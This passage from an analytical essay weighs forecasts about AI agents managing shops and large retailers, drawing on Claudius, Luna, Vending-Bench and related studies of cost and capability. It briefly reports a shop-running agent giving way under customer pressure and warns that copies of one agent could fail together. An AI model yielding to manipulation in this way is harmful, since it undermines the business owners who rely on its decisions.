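| Serving customers and handling complaints | Excluded |
| Hiring and supervising staff | Excluded |
| Attracting customers | Mostly excluded |
| Keeping the business going from month to month | Excluded as open-ended work |

The index also gives the agent a client, a fixed task and a fair price, all of which a business owner has to find. Its instructions forbid the agent from asking questions. Each project stands alone, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. Mona's mistakes mostly did cause later problems. A missed order deadline led to an expensive emergency delivery and then to a barista coming in on his day off.

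Fable 5.2's score is therefore strong evidence that the models of late 2026 can do far more paid work than Claudius could. But an owner would learn little from it about whether Fable 5.2 could stock a shop with things people want.

### Are AI middle managers on the horizon?

Anthropic's forecast that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon" depends on its diagnosis that better tools and models could fix many of Claudius's faults. The shop had just lost money, so the forecast does not depend on the argument from success.

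The diagnosis proved right about buying and pricing for honest customers, but less accurate about resisting pressure. Phase two also tested the forecast, perhaps more directly than Anthropic intended, because Seymour Cash was an AI manager supervising another agent. Cash helped little, though a supervisor running on a different model from Claudius's might have done better.

On a modest reading, Anthropic's forecast of an AI system telling people what to order and stock came true within a year. By April 2026 Luna was giving instructions to paid clerks, one of whom called it a "decent manager". Andon Labs' interventions hardly count against this reading, because middle managers also have superiors.

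The store does not yet support the stronger reading that employers will choose AI managers because they do comparable work for less money. Its computing bill was $26,000 in four months. At that rate it would be $78,000 a year, more than one and a half full-time clerks would earn at the lead clerk's $24 an hour. An agent that worked less constantly could cost much less. A model writes 60 to 100 million output tokens in a year of Vending-Bench 2, which would cost between $2,400 and $4,000 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, plus a charge for the text it reads.

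It is also unclear whether the work is comparable. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that staff at the research institute Epoch AI regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65 per cent. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the institute's standard for an employee. Planning research is closer to management than graphic design is, but it still differs a good deal from supervising a shop. For now, these results favour using AI to assist human managers over using it to replace them.

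The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because Anthropic gave no date and did not know whether such agents would replace existing managers or create new kinds of business. To be useful to employers, it would need to specify a job, a cost and a year.

### Zero years to a vending company, two to Walmart?

Petersson's forecast is bolder and easier to test. He put AI at "zero years" from running a vending company and perhaps two from running something like Walmart. His main evidence was the office machine, so he was arguing from success in an easy shop to success in a harder business.

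"Zero years" is plausible for a vending company's decisions about stock and prices, but nobody has yet shown it for the whole company. The office machine showed that an agent could choose stock and set prices at a few friendly sites. A vending company also has to persuade building owners to accept its machines, plan restocking routes, repair breakdowns and pay tax in each place it trades. The *AutoVend* simulation covers some of this, but a simple stock-control program beat four of the five language models there, so a company that wanted to automate its ordering might not need an AI agent.

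The Walmart estimate requires a much larger extrapolation. Petersson himself said that agents do better at simpler operations, and Vendo had just lost track of orders when about 25 journalists used it at once. A large chain handles thousands of such demands every minute. Anthropic also warned after the first phase that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. If a chain ran its stores with copies of one agent, they could all order too many candles on the same morning, whereas one store manager's mistake would leave a surplus in only one store.

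In other ways, a huge retailer might suit an AI better than a small gift shop. Luna sold about seven items a day and could learn little from so few sales, whereas Walmart has an enormous record of what people buy. Walmart could also spread the cost of computing over far more sales, and it already has suppliers, warehouses and customers. Petersson's estimates rank businesses on a single scale from simple to complex, but an agent could find some parts of Walmart easier to run than the Union Street shop and other parts far too difficult.

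Petersson's timetable also relies on rapid progress in the models. According to Lichtenberg, he said at *Fortune*'s June conference that AIs would be smarter than humans within two or three years. The rise in the Remote Labor Index makes that easier to believe than it was in 2025. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) already considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. But Mollick's definition deliberately leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. Lichtenberg also reports that Petersson's estimates depend more on regulation and physical unpredictability than on intelligence. If so, smarter models alone would not enable AI to run Walmart within two years.

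Petersson advised large companies to build a "shadow copy", an AI that runs the company on paper alongside the real managers, and to look at where it fails. This would be cheap and fairly safe, and it would use a real company's problems to test the abilities that the office shop missed. But nobody outside the company would react to the AI's decisions. If the AI priced a television at $300 and the human manager chose $350, the company would learn how many it sold at $350 but could only estimate how many it would have sold at $300. To find out, it would have to let the AI set the price in some of its stores.
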